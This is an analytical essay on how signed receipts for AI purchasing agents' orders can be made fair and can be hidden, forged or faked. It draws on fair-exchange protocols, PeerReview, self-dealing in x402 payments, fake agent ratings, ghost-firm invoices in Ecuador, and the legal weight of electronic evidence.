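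When two parties reveal their secrets bit by bit, one that stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other needs about twice as much computing time to work out the missing secrets. This is fair only if their computers are about equally powerful. Chatterjee and Raman (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, call such protocols impractical because that assumption may be unrealistic and the number of messages can be very large. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* avoids the assumption by adding a judge, whom the parties call on only in a dispute and who needs no record of earlier cases.

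Even and colleagues also mention a much simpler remedy, a cancellation centre. The agent signs the order, and if the supplier doesn't countersign within a reasonable time, the agent sends a cancellation to the centre. A contract is binding only if neither party cancelled it during an agreed period. This would limit how long the supplier could wait for a better price. But an arbitrator would have to be sure the centre had not lost or hidden a cancellation, so the centre would need a complete record too.

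### Zhou and Gollmann's protocol

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a third party but give it little to do. The sender first delivers the message in encrypted form, and then releases the key through the third party. For the pump order, the protocol has five steps:

1. The agent encrypts the order with a key it has chosen, and sends the encrypted order to the supplier with a label that identifies the exchange. It signs both, together with the supplier's name.
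2. The supplier, which cannot read the order yet, signs the agent's name, the label and the encrypted order, and returns its signature.
3. The agent sends the key to the third party, with a signature that covers the key, the label and the supplier's name.
4. The third party signs the key, the label and both names, and puts the result in a public directory. The supplier fetches it and decrypts the order.
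5. The agent fetches the same signed key from the directory.

To prove that the supplier received the order, the agent's side shows the supplier's signature from step 2 and the signed key. To prove that the agent sent it, the supplier shows the agent's signature from step 1 and the signed key. If the agent stops after step 2, its receipt is for an order the supplier couldn't read, and an arbitrator would reject that receipt. The agent can complete its evidence only by submitting the key, which lets the supplier complete its own. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to this protocol because a single event, the third party's publication of the key, gives both sides the evidence they were missing.

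Bella and Paulson checked this reasoning in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol* using Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model allows any number of parties, who may run several exchanges at once and abandon any of them. They proved that if the agent has the signed key, the third party must have published it. The supplier could therefore have fetched the key, but the evidence does not show that it did. A supplier that does not want to know about an order can leave the key in the directory, but it then lacks the evidence it would need against the agent.

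The supplier still carries some risk. Kim, Park and Baek point out in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol* that the outcome depends on whether the sender submits the key. After step 2, the supplier has signed for an order it can't read and may have to wait indefinitely for the key. The supplier could limit the wait by including a deadline in its signature, if the third party refused late keys.

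Each entry in the public directory names both parties, so the manufacturer, as the agent's owner, could see that its agent had completed an exchange with the supplier even if the operator had discarded everything. But competitors could see this too, and anyone who had intercepted the encrypted order could decrypt it with the published key.

The protocol also proves only that the supplier received the order. To get equally good evidence that the agent received the supplier's answer, the two sides would have to run it again with their roles reversed. The third party would then have to publish 200,000 keys a day for a firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a day.

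### Calling the third party only after a fault

In 1997 Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed "optimistic" protocols, in which the third party acts only if something goes wrong. In *Efficient non-repudiation protocol*, published the same year, Zhou and Gollmann presented a variant of their own protocol that uses the third party only if one side can't get its evidence from the other.

Chatterjee and Raman describe the usual pattern as four messages. The agent declares that it intends to sign the order, and the supplier declares the same. The agent then sends its actual signature, and the supplier replies with its own. If both are honest, the third party never hears of the order. If one of them stops, the other has a remedy:

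| Last message to arrive | Who is left waiting | What that party can ask of the third party |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's declaration | The agent | To cancel the exchange |
| The supplier's declaration | The supplier | To replace the agent's signature, using the agent's declaration |
| The agent's signature | The agent | To replace the supplier's signature, using the supplier's declaration |

The third party handles requests in the order they arrive, so neither side can cancel an exchange that the third party has already completed for the other. Messages between the third party and each side must eventually arrive, but messages between the agent and the supplier may be lost. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) describes a version in which either side can end the exchange fairly and in a timely way without the other's cooperation.

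A third party can replace a missing signature on a contract because it knows what the signature should cover. A receipt is harder to replace because the third party does not know what the counterparty did. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, calls an item "generatable" if the third party can produce it when one side fails to deliver. The third party can replace the supplier's signature on an order for 40 pumps, but it does not know whether the supplier's service entered 40 in its database, refused the order or crashed. At most, it could certify that it forwarded the order and received no answer.

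If the supplier has already written a receipt, it can give the agent an encrypted copy that only the third party can open, before the agent gives up anything of value, such as a signed payment. If the supplier later withheld the receipt, the third party would decrypt the copy. Pagnia and colleagues note that with a simple version of this method the supplier could encrypt rubbish, and the third party would find out only when it tried to open the copy. The third party could then prove that the supplier had cheated, but the agent would still have no receipt.

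Alternatively, the third party could undo the other half of the exchange. Card payments are reversible for a limited period, so a card network could return the manufacturer's money if no receipt arrived. This isn't possible with an ordinary x402 payment, which is final.

Schunter proved that optimistic fair contract signing takes at least four messages on a network with unpredictable delays, if an arbitrator must be able to check the contract without the third party's help. With predictable delays, three are enough. A fair receipt for a delivered message takes only two if the recipient has no right to refuse delivery. An ordinary web request and its response are also two messages, so a service that agreed in advance to acknowledge every request might not need any extra messages.

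These protocols are also easy to get wrong. In *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, Shmatikov and Mitchell used an automatic tool to analyze the protocol of Asokan and colleagues and found that a dishonest participant could produce inconsistent versions of a contract or replay old messages. They also showed how to repair the protocol. In *Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder*, Klay, Santiago and Vigneron (2007) found two previously unknown attacks on a later optimistic protocol. A developer of agent receipts would do better to adopt a protocol that has survived this kind of analysis than to invent one.

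In Mih's four-step exchange, markers for unfinished exchanges record that the supplier did not sign, but nobody can provide the missing signature. At best, such a design achieves what Pagnia and colleagues would call weak fairness, in which the honest party can prove to a court that it followed the protocol. They warn that lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain, which matters a great deal for an order worth a few dollars.

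### How PeerReview deals with silence

In all these protocols, a party who has stopped responding looks the same as one with a slow connection. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) therefore treats silence differently from proven misconduct. It is a system for computers that belong to different organisations and have to cooperate, for example in a shared email network. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and is checked by an assigned group of other computers.

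Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier both belonged to such a network. The agent's computer would log the order and send it to the supplier with a signed hash of its latest log entry. The supplier's computer would log the order's arrival and return an acknowledgment with a signed hash of its own. If no acknowledgment came, this would follow:

1. The agent's computer sends the signed order to the supplier's checkers as a challenge.
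2. The checkers confirm that the order is properly signed, and forward it to the supplier.
3. If the supplier acknowledges the order, the matter is closed, even if it is seeing the order for the first time.
4. If it doesn't answer, the checkers mark it as "suspected". Other members can fetch the challenge from them and reach the same conclusion.
5. The suspicion lasts until the supplier answers. Meanwhile, the other members can refuse to deal with it.

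A supplier that stays silent can be "suspected", but it can be "exposed" only with proof, such as two signed hashes that cannot belong to the same log. Under the system's assumptions, an honest computer is never exposed and does not stay suspected forever.

For receipts, the challenge improves on the manufacturer's own statement that the supplier did not reply. The checkers deliver the order again, so the supplier can't keep claiming that it never arrived. An honest supplier can clear itself with almost no effort, but it must treat the repeated order as the same order. The nonce in a signed request allows it to do this.

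PeerReview also lets a computer be challenged to produce missing log entries. A computer that has signed two hashes of its log must produce all the entries between them, and those entries must link one hash to the other. If suppliers chained their receipts in this way, a manufacturer with two receipts could demand the ones between. A supplier that refused would become suspected, and a false chain would expose it. Some of those receipts would belong to other customers, so the supplier would need a separate chain for each customer or a way to reveal only hashes.

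The system would be difficult to apply in full to ordinary commerce, because a supplier is unlikely to give its ordering software to its competitors and customers. The checkers need a copy of each computer's software to check its behaviour as well as its record-keeping. They run the copy on the computer's logged inputs and compare the results. The strictest version is also practical only for networks of a few hundred computers, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows much larger networks.

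PeerReview can detect a fault only if it affects a message that an honest computer sees. If the operator and the supplier agree to conceal an order, neither will challenge the other. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault no honest computer can observe is "of little practical relevance", since the dishonest computers appear to behave correctly to everyone else. That may be true of a file-sharing network, but a concealed order matters to the manufacturer, which pays for the pumps whether or not it saw any of the messages.

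### Which remedies would reveal a missing receipt

Figuera suggests heartbeats, signed query answers, full log scans and the use of several logs. Numbering the receipts is a further possibility. Their effect depends on how far the missing receipt got:

| Remedy | The log leaves a receipt out of its answer | The supplier signs a receipt but never logs it | Nobody makes a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
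| Numbered receipts | Reveals a gap when a later number appears | Reveals a gap when a later number appears | No effect |
| Heartbeats with a running count | Reveals a gap at the next heartbeat | Reveals a gap at the next heartbeat | No effect |
| Signed exhaustive answers | Makes the omission provable if the receipt turns up | No effect | No effect |
| Full log scan | Finds the receipt | No effect | No effect |
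| Several logs | Finds the receipt if another log returns it | No effect | No effect |

If the supplier numbered each customer's receipts 1, 2, 3 and so on, a manufacturer that found only 1, 2 and 4 would know to ask for 3. The check works even without a log, so it would also reveal a receipt that the operator had discarded. In Sello, the number could go in the encrypted optional fields, where competitors couldn't use it to count orders. A single series for all customers would not work, because each customer would see gaps left by the others' receipts.

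Like a hash chain, numbering doesn't reveal a receipt missing from the end. The supplier could cover this case by signing a monthly statement of the last number it used. It could still cheat by leaving an order out of the series or giving two receipts the same number. The manufacturer would notice a duplicate only if it saw both receipts.

**Heartbeats.** In Figuera's sketch, the agent's token names a set of services that must issue signed messages at set intervals, whether or not the agent has called them. A power cut or software fault could stop these heartbeats during a session, so Figuera goes too far in calling their absence "positive evidence of suppression". As in PeerReview, silence should lead first to a question and then to suspicion.

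A heartbeat shows that a service was able to report at that moment. Unless the heartbeat includes the number of receipts issued so far, a supplier could omit the receipt for one order and keep sending heartbeats normally. The sketch also omits a necessary step. A service the agent has never called has not seen the token or the owner's key in it, so the owner or the token's issuer would have to register the token beforehand.

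Shorter heartbeat intervals add more data to the logs. If five services each logged a heartbeat for an agent every minute, and each heartbeat were the size of a Sello receipt, the logs would gain 7,200 heartbeats, or about 3.4 megabytes, per agent per day, even if the agent placed only a few orders.

**Signed exhaustive answers.** At present a log can return ten matching receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will have valid inclusion proofs. Figuera proposes that the log sign a statement that its list includes every match up to a given tree size. The log's operator could still lie, but if the supplier later produced another matching receipt with an inclusion proof for that tree size, the manufacturer could prove that the signed statement was false. Lying would be a considerable risk because the operator can't know who has kept a copy of an omitted receipt.

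A log could go further by keeping a second tree, sorted by token reference. The manufacturer could then check for itself that no entry lay between two neighbouring ones. Someone would still have to compare the two trees periodically to make sure the sorted one omitted nothing.

**Full log scans.** If the manufacturer downloads the whole log, checks it against the co-signed root and searches it on its own computer, the log's operator can't falsify the search results. Incomplete indexes also stop mattering, because the search doesn't use them. For a large shared log, the download could be tens of gigabytes a day, but many owners could share the cost by paying two or three independent firms to scan the log and answer searches. An owner that received different answers from two firms would know that at least one was wrong. A scan still can't find a receipt filed under a token the owner doesn't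 know about.

If the supplier submits each receipt to three independent logs and the manufacturer searches all three, a receipt stays hidden only if all three logs omit it. Sello would need a small change in practice, with the supplier signing a separate copy for each log, because a receipt is valid only in the log its header names. Figuera's rule for merging duplicates would then count the copies as one event if they had the same time. Using several logs does not protect against the supplier, which can leave a receipt out of all three.

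None of the five remedies helps if the agent ordered from a supplier that issues no receipts, or if the supplier never made one. Figuera suggests comparing the receipts with the operator's own traces of the agent's work. According to Figuera, a call that appears in the traces but has no receipt would mean that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding, but it could also mean that the service's signing software failed or that the receipt was late. The comparison would not reveal an order missing from both records.

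To find such an order, the manufacturer needs another record that meets the coverage condition. If the agent can pay from only one account, the manufacturer can match each payment on the bank statement to one receipt and investigate any payment left over. It would find the 20th order this way even if the operator and the supplier had both kept quiet. An email or a false tip involves no payment, so to detect one the owner would need a gateway run by someone other than the operator.

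## Who can forge a receipt, and what exposes the forgery?

Suppose the manufacturer finds a receipt for 40 pumps that it never ordered. The supplier's key signed it, the log contains it, and witnesses have co-signed the root. These checks rule out a forger who lacks the supplier's key. They don't rule out a thief who has copied the key, or a supplier that lies, because a key signs a false statement as readily as a true one. The best way to investigate depends on who could have gained:

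| Who makes the false receipt | What they control | Why they might do it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Neither the key nor the service | To invent a purchase or an asset |
| A thief | A copy of the supplier's key | To support a false claim |
| The supplier | Its own key and clock | To move a sale to another date, or bill for it twice |
| The supplier and the operator | The key and the agent | To bill the owner for something that never happened |
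| The operator, through a sham counterparty | Both sides of the deal | To build a good record for its agent |

### Forged bank letters

Auditors face the same problem when they check a company's cash by asking its bank to confirm the balance. Bonlat, a subsidiary of the Italian dairy company Parmalat, supposedly held €3.95 billion at Bank of America at the end of 2002. According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2003), Bonlat's auditors certified its accounts based on a forged confirmation, and the money did not exist. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* gives the date on the document as 6 March 2003. On 17 December the auditor, Grant Thornton, asked the bank about the account, and the bank replied the same day that Bonlat didn't have one.

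A digital signature would probably have stopped this forgery, provided the auditor had obtained the bank's public key from the bank and not from Parmalat. The forger would then have needed the bank's private key.

In a less reassuring case, EY, the auditor of the German payment company Wirecard, reported in June 2020 false confirmations for money in trust accounts at two Philippine banks. Wirecard then admitted that the money, €1.9 billion, probably did not exist (Malay Mail, 2020). Both banks said Wirecard had never been a client, and Chanjaroen (2020) reported that none of the money had entered the Philippine financial system. One of the banks, BDO Unibank, blamed a rogue employee for forging its officers' signatures (Fortune, 2020). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the expected date of the verdict on the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants.

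In a later article, Fortune (2020) describes two common ways to fake a confirmation: forging the whole document, or bribing or coercing someone at the bank to issue a false one on genuine letterhead. Signatures defeat the first method, but they don't stop an insider who can use the bank's key. A supplier can make this harder by keeping its key in hardware that signs only what is in the order database. But an employee who can add a false order to the database would still get a valid receipt for it.

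The current US standard on confirmations is *AS 2310* (2023), from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, and requires the auditor to choose the items to confirm, send each request directly to the bank or customer, and get the answer directly from them. If the answer goes to anyone else, the auditor has to ask for it again. According to an SEC release, the PCAOB revised the old standard partly because auditors were increasingly using electronic intermediaries, and partly because its inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations.

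A signed receipt can safely pass through the operator's hands, because the operator can't alter it. An auditor should still choose which orders to check and contact the supplier at an address the operator did not provide. The PCAOB also notes that a "blank form", which asks for a figure without stating it, may produce more reliable evidence, although fewer people reply. The auditor would ask the supplier how many pumps the manufacturer ordered on Monday, without mentioning 40.

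### What a thief needs besides the key

Sello limits the damage from a stolen signing key by rejecting receipts logged after the key's revocation. To forge a receipt, a thief also needs the hash of the agent's token and the manufacturer's encryption key. Anyone can copy the hash from earlier receipts in the log, but the encryption key is in the token itself.

The operator already has the token, so it is well placed to use a stolen key. An operator that kept $2,000 meant for market data could forge a receipt showing that its agent had bought the data. The supplier could expose the forgery by comparing the log with its own list of orders. Requiring the agent's signature on each order would not help, because the operator usually controls that key too.

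The XAIP format handles stolen keys less well. Xkumakichi requires verifiers to use the signer's current keys. Once the signer removes a stolen key, forgeries made with it stop verifying, but genuine receipts made with the same key can stop verifying too. Anyone who wants to keep using the old receipts has to save the old public key and needs a trustworthy timestamp, such as log time, to separate the genuine receipts from the forged ones.

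### False dates and repeated receipts

A supplier might want an order from 3 April to count toward its March sales, perhaps because a bonus depends on them. It can date the receipt 31 March, but the log time will be 3 April or later. An auditor who queries every gap of more than a day would notice this receipt, but would miss one dated 31 March for an order placed on 1 April.

A receipt's log time shows only that the supplier had signed it by then. The supplier could receive an order on 28 March, wait until 3 April to sign for it, and record it as having just arrived to hide a late delivery, and nothing in the log would look wrong. The agent's side could have a timestamp authority sign for the order on 28 March, which would prove that the order existed by then, but not that the supplier had received it.

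A service that charges by the request can overcharge by signing a second receipt for the same request. Figuera's rule for merging duplicates would not stop this, because the service writes the time on the receipt and can make the copy count as a new request by changing the time by one second. Adding a new reference number to the response would also get past the rule, because it changes the output hash. The rule therefore catches accidental duplicates but not deliberate ones. The nonce in a signed request is a better defence.

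### A supplier and an operator acting together

If the operator cooperates, its agent can sign as many requests as the supplier wants. The operator and supplier could invent an order for 40 pumps at $500 each, with both signatures valid, then bill the manufacturer $20,000 and share the money.

Figuera suggests looking for agreement among several services. A real order for pumps also involves a carrier and a bank, so a supplier's receipt that no other service supports is suspicious. If each of three services had an independent 10% chance of joining a fraud, all three would join only one time in a thousand. But the operator often chooses the services and can pick a carrier it knows will cooperate. The calculation holds only if someone else chooses them, as the auditor does under the PCAOB standard.

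This defence is also of little use while so few services issue receipts, because a missing carrier receipt is not evidence against the supplier. The manufacturer can still check a pump order by counting what arrived in its warehouse. A data search involves no carrier and leaves nothing to count, so the only records may come from the operator and the service.

### What a false record costs to build

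Figuera's protocol assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. An operator can get around this by running the services itself. Suppose a marketplace gives bigger contracts to purchasing agents with 1,000 receipts for completed orders. The operator sets up several "suppliers" that sell nothing, and its agent places orders with them. Every receipt is valid, and the money the agent pays comes back to the operator. This is worthwhile if:

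```
G  >  n × ( s/m + r + f )
```

- *G* is the extra profit the operator expects from the record;
- *n* is the number of receipts it needs;
- *s* is the cost of setting up one sham counterparty, including any identity check;
- *m* is the most receipts the marketplace will count from one counterparty;
- *r* is the cost of making and logging a receipt;
- *f* is the fee lost on each payment.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The record is worth $3,000 to the operator, and each payment is $5. A sham counterparty costs 50 cents to set up, and each receipt costs a tenth of a cent. At first the marketplace charges no fee and counts up to 50 receipts from each counterparty, so the operator needs 20 shams. The last four rows each change only the rule named:

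| Marketplace's rule | Shams needed | Total cost | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rules | 20 | $11 | $2,989 |
| A 2% fee on each payment | 20 | $111 | $2,889 |
| A $100 identity check for each counterparty | 20 | $2,011 | $989 |
| A limit of 10 receipts per counterparty | 100 | $51 | $2,949 |
| The identity check and the limit of 10 | 100 | $10,051 | −$7,051 |

The fee alone would stop the fraud only if it were about $2.99 on each $5 payment, and honest agents would have to pay it too. An identity check is easier on honest suppliers, because each pays for it once and can spread the cost over all its customers. The limit on receipts does almost nothing while a new sham supplier costs 50 cents, but it works well with the identity check. The limit also means that an honest agent with three regular suppliers could never have more than 30 receipts counted.

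The operator can respond by sharing the shams among several agents. If ten agents each need 1,000 receipts, each of the same 100 shams could issue ten receipts to every agent. The total cost would be about $10,060 and the gain $30,000. The marketplace would have to look for groups of counterparties that deal only with one operator's agents and count each group as a single counterparty, so that the 1,000 receipts in each agent's record would count as ten.

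Catching some of the false records also helps. If the marketplace rejects half of them before they bring in any profit, one agent's expected gain falls to $1,500. The $100 identity check would then be enough without the lower limit.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a way to limit the influence of fake identities without identifying them. It uses a trust network in which agents extend limited capacity to one another. Fake agents can extend any amount to one another, but this does not increase what honest agents extend to them. If honest firms will risk $500 in total on an operator's services, adding 1,000 fake agents leaves the total at $500. The operator could still earn trust through honest work and then abuse it, up to the limit. Honest newcomers would struggle to gain trust because nobody has extended them any capacity yet.

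### Payments that come back to the payer

Self-dealing is already common in agent payments. Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of x402 payments on Base stayed within one wallet or a group of linked wallets. In 21.2% of all payments, the payer and payee were the same wallet or belonged to a closed group that no money left. Another 63.8% were between wallets in linked groups that were not completely closed. The researchers linked wallets that had received money from the same source or had improbably similar addresses, then followed the payments to see whether the money came back.

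In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27.1 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. Of the $415,765 that reached this address, $408,848 went back to the funder. The remaining $6,917 is only about a fiftieth of a cent per payment, because facilitators paid the blockchain's charges. Public indices that rank services by their number of payments give people a reason to do this.

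The researchers make no claim about anyone's intentions. A company that holds its customers' wallets might also produce a linked group by funding them all from one account. The researchers counted payments, not receipts, but x402's receipt extension signs a receipt automatically after each successful payment, so a service in one of these groups could have had a valid receipt for every payment.

On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and the researchers estimate an immediate drop of about 684,000 payments a day. The fee may explain only part of the drop, because some of the groups were winding down that month. A fee matters much more to someone inflating a payment count than to the operator in the example. At a tenth of a cent each, 31.6 million payments would cost about $31,600, while 1,000 would cost $1.

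The time of day is another clue. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varied over 24 hours, with zero meaning no variation. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services and 0.08 for payers in the provably circular payments. But an honest agent may also work around the clock, and a forger could easily add a daily pattern to a script.

### Fake ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents have identities and anyone can rate them. Its rules forbid an agent's owner to rate the agent, but the owner can open another wallet and rate it from there. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The study flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first source of money:

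| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Wallets that share a source of money may belong to different people, such as honest customers of the same wallet company, so the test may flag some real reviewers. It will also miss a forger who funds each wallet from a different source. The finding that the ratings lack evidence is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how the study linked the wallets.

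The registry itself summarizes ratings with a simple average, and its rules allow almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one extra top rating would raise the typical agent's average to 90. An average like this needs a limit on each reviewer's influence, just as the marketplace needs a limit on receipts from each counterparty.

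The study recommends that each rating refer to a real payment or task. A payment requirement would stop ratings from people who have never paid anyone but, judging by Ling's figures, would do little against self-dealing. A forger who controls both wallets can send the payment from one to the other and back for a fraction of a cent. A receipt from the forger's own service would be no better. The study also recommends limiting the influence of each source of funds and making influence more expensive as the amount at stake rises, and these two measures would do more against self-dealing.

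### Fake invoices in Ecuador

Tax authorities have dealt for years with "ghost firms", which issue false invoices for goods or services they never sold. Their clients use the invoices to claim tax deductions. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studied 811 ghosts identified by Ecuador's tax authority. In 2015, about 5% of the firms in the study claimed deductions for purchases from at least one ghost. On average, these made up 14.1% of a claiming firm's purchases by value. The false purchases between 2010 and 2015 totalled $2.1 billion, which is probably an underestimate because the authority is unlikely to have found every ghost.

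The authority began with firms that appeared as suppliers on other firms' tax returns but declared little or no income themselves. It tried to contact them, published a list of those it couldn't reach, and removed any that proved they existed. Someone checking agent receipts could similarly look for suppliers with thousands of receipts but no sign of staff, stock or other customers.

The invoices also had unusual patterns, which the authority did not know about when it drew up its list:

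- **Timing:** Purchases from ghosts in December were more than twice the monthly average for the first half of the year. The same clients' purchases from other firms were only about 6% higher in December.
- **Round numbers:** 6.5% of purchases from ghosts were multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of other purchases.
- **Bank payments:** Many ghost invoices were for just under $5,000, the amount above which Ecuador requires firms to pay through the banking system.

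The cluster below $5,000 suggests that having to use a bank deters fraud, because a larger invoice would have required the ghost to have a traceable bank account and the client to move real money. The traceable account is probably the more important requirement, since the x402 figures show that moving money is a weak obstacle if the money can come straight back. A new blockchain wallet doesn't identify its owner in the way a bank account does.

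Identity checks can also fail, because the nominal owner of a ghost may be a shell company, a dead person or a victim of identity theft. In the model, *s* would then be the price of a stolen identity, which may be less than the price of an honest check. A ghost can also serve many clients, like the shams shared among ten agents. The 811 ghosts in Ecuador supplied invoices to 22,630 firms over the six years.

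Chasing ghost firms achieves little because they can disappear and reopen under other names. In 2016 the tax authority therefore wrote to their clients, sending 2,382 corporate income tax notices that told 1,589 companies to remove the false deductions. About a quarter of the notices led to a corrected return within 90 days, and the companies reported $20.6 million more in income tax. Similarly, a marketplace that found a sham counterparty could remove that party's receipts from every agent's record and require the operators to explain them.

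### Who controls the second key

Agent receipts need a similar check on the parties behind the signatures. Xkumakichi recommends that anyone who derives a reputation from receipts record how many different callers contributed to it. The count exposes a tool whose good record comes from a single caller, but not an operator that created 100 callers for a few cents each.

The PCAOB's rules on intermediaries contain a better test. Before using an outside company to pass on confirmations, an auditor must ask whether the audited firm could override that company's controls through ownership, financial ties, contractual rights or any other relationship. If it could, the auditor must not use the intermediary. A manufacturer can similarly ask whether its operator owns part of a supplier, provides most of the supplier's income or hosts the supplier's ordering service. An operator that runs the server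 may be able to use the supplier's key without owning any of the company.

Checking that a supplier is independent of the operator requires company registers, contracts and bank records, and takes much longer than verifying a signature. The check is reasonable for a supplier that takes $20,000 orders or accounts for much of an agent's record, but not for a data service that charges 32 cents. The manufacturer may also have to repeat it, because a supplier that was independent in January could belong to the operator by June, and its receipts would still carry the same valid signature.

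## What is a genuine receipt worth in a dispute, and what if the service will not sign?

Once the manufacturer knows that the supplier is independent and the receipt for 40 pumps is genuine, it still has to win the dispute. An arbitrator may have to decide several facts about the order, and the receipt is good evidence for some of them and no evidence for others.

### Seven facts about one order

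| Fact in dispute | What the receipt contributes | What else the arbitrator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's key signed this receipt | A valid signature | Proof that the key belonged to the supplier at the log time |
| A request arrived | The supplier's statement that it did | Nothing, if the supplier denies it; the agent's signed order, if the manufacturer denies it |
| The request was for 40 pumps | Usually a hash of the order | A copy of the order that matches the hash |
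| The manufacturer's agent sent it | A hash of the access token | The issuer's record of whose agent held the token, or the agent's own signature |
| The manufacturer had authorised it | Nothing | Signed purchase limits or an approval that covers this order |
| The supplier did what it agreed to do | The supplier's word, such as "success" | The carrier's delivery record and a warehouse count |
| The pumps were the right ones, and they work | Nothing | The specification and an inspection report |

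All the other facts depend on the first. Mih writes that a record's evidentiary weight is "bounded by the binding of keys to organizations". Mih's draft therefore requires a credential from an authority that the verifier already accepts and that neither party runs. This rules out the common shortcut of accepting whatever key a company presents first.

A click on "OK" in the agent's chat window is not enough to establish authorisation, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the email to a press address. The permission should come from a separate authorisation server. For the pumps, it should name the supplier, the model and the maximum quantity. One permission could cover a batch of orders. Even then, no record would show what the employee understood when approving it.

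An accurate receipt system can also be wrong in many of the cases that reach an arbitrator. For example, a supplier might handle 20,000 orders a year with software that misreads one order in 2,000 and repeats the mistake in the receipt. Buyers dispute all ten of these orders, and another 30 disputes come from buyers whose own agents made the mistake. The receipts are right for 99.95% of all orders but only 75% of the disputed ones. If the supplier relies on its own receipt, the arbitrator should therefore look for the agent's signed order rather than rely on the system's overall accuracy.

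### What older acknowledgements prove

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* in 1996 as a statute that countries can copy into their own law. Under Article 14, an acknowledgement creates a presumption that the message arrived, but not that its content matches what the sender sent. If the supplier replies "order received", the manufacturer can rely on that to show that an order arrived, but not that it was for 40. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, sets the same limit. A receipt with a hash of the order is also evidence of what the order said, because the manufacturer can compare the hash with its own copy.

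Article 14 also helps a buyer whose supplier waits to see how prices move before answering. The buyer can make its order conditional on an acknowledgement, and the law then treats the order as never sent until the acknowledgement arrives. But unless the buyer and supplier have agreed on a form, any conduct that shows the order arrived counts as an acknowledgement, including shipping the pumps. A buyer that wants a signed receipt should agree on that with the supplier beforehand.

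Article 13 of the UNCITRAL model law, on attribution, treats a message as the sender's own if it came from a system programmed on the sender's behalf to operate automatically. A purchasing agent probably fits that description. The manufacturer might then have to pay for an order it never authorised, and recover the money from the vendor that ran the agent.

Business messaging systems have a more exact acknowledgement. Under AS2, which the IETF published as RFC 4130 in 2005, a buyer's server can send a signed order and ask for a signed receipt. The supplier's server checks the buyer's signature, hashes the content it received, and signs a reply containing the hash and a status such as "processed". If the hash matches the one the buyer's server computed, the supplier can't plausibly claim later that it received an order for a different quantity.

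The status "processed" describes what the messaging software did, so a supplier can return it and still refuse the order. Firms that trade this way often send a separate purchase order acknowledgement, which accepts, rejects or changes each line of the order. If the supplier signs that document too, the manufacturer has most of what a receipt for an agent's order would provide, but not an independent timestamp or a public log. The two firms have to exchange certificates and set up the connection in advance, which suits regular suppliers better than a data service an agent has just found.

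The European Union has a legal category for delivery through a third party. Its eIDAS regulation of 2014 defines registered electronic delivery services, which carry messages and provide evidence of sending and receipt. If a service has "qualified" status, which requires approval from a national supervisor, courts presume that:

- the data is intact;
- the identified sender sent it;
- the identified addressee received it;
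- the recorded dates and times are accurate.

The manufacturer could send its order this way without asking the supplier to sign anything, but the supplier would have to accept messages through the service. The evidence would also not cover anything that happened after delivery.

The same regulation also lets a willing supplier use a qualified electronic seal, which is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature. The seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from that organisation. A qualified timestamp creates a similar presumption about the time. The key in a Sello registry would not be enough for these presumptions, because the supplier would also need a qualified certificate and an approved signing device. However, an EU court could not reject an ordinary signed receipt merely because it was electronic or lacked qualified status.

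### How an American court would treat a receipt

In the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, hearsay is a person's statement from outside the current proceeding that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The treatment of a receipt therefore depends on who offers it and against whom:

| Who offers the receipt | Against whom | Likely treatment |
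|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | The supplier | Not hearsay, because it is the opposing party's own statement |
| The supplier | The manufacturer | The supplier must show that software produced it or that it is a business record |
| The manufacturer | The vendor that ran the agent | The same, and the manufacturer may need the supplier's help |

*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time*, a 2016 article on electronic evidence, explains that the definition of hearsay covers only what a person states, so it excludes a time or an account number that a machine recorded automatically. Text that a person typed is still covered. If a sales clerk added "customer confirmed 60 by phone" to the receipt's optional fields, the supplier would need a hearsay exception for that note, even if software produced the rest of the receipt.

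The exception for business records applies only if someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time, and the business routinely makes and keeps such records. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation was untrustworthy. Log time is useful because it can show that the supplier signed on the day of the order rather than after the dispute began.

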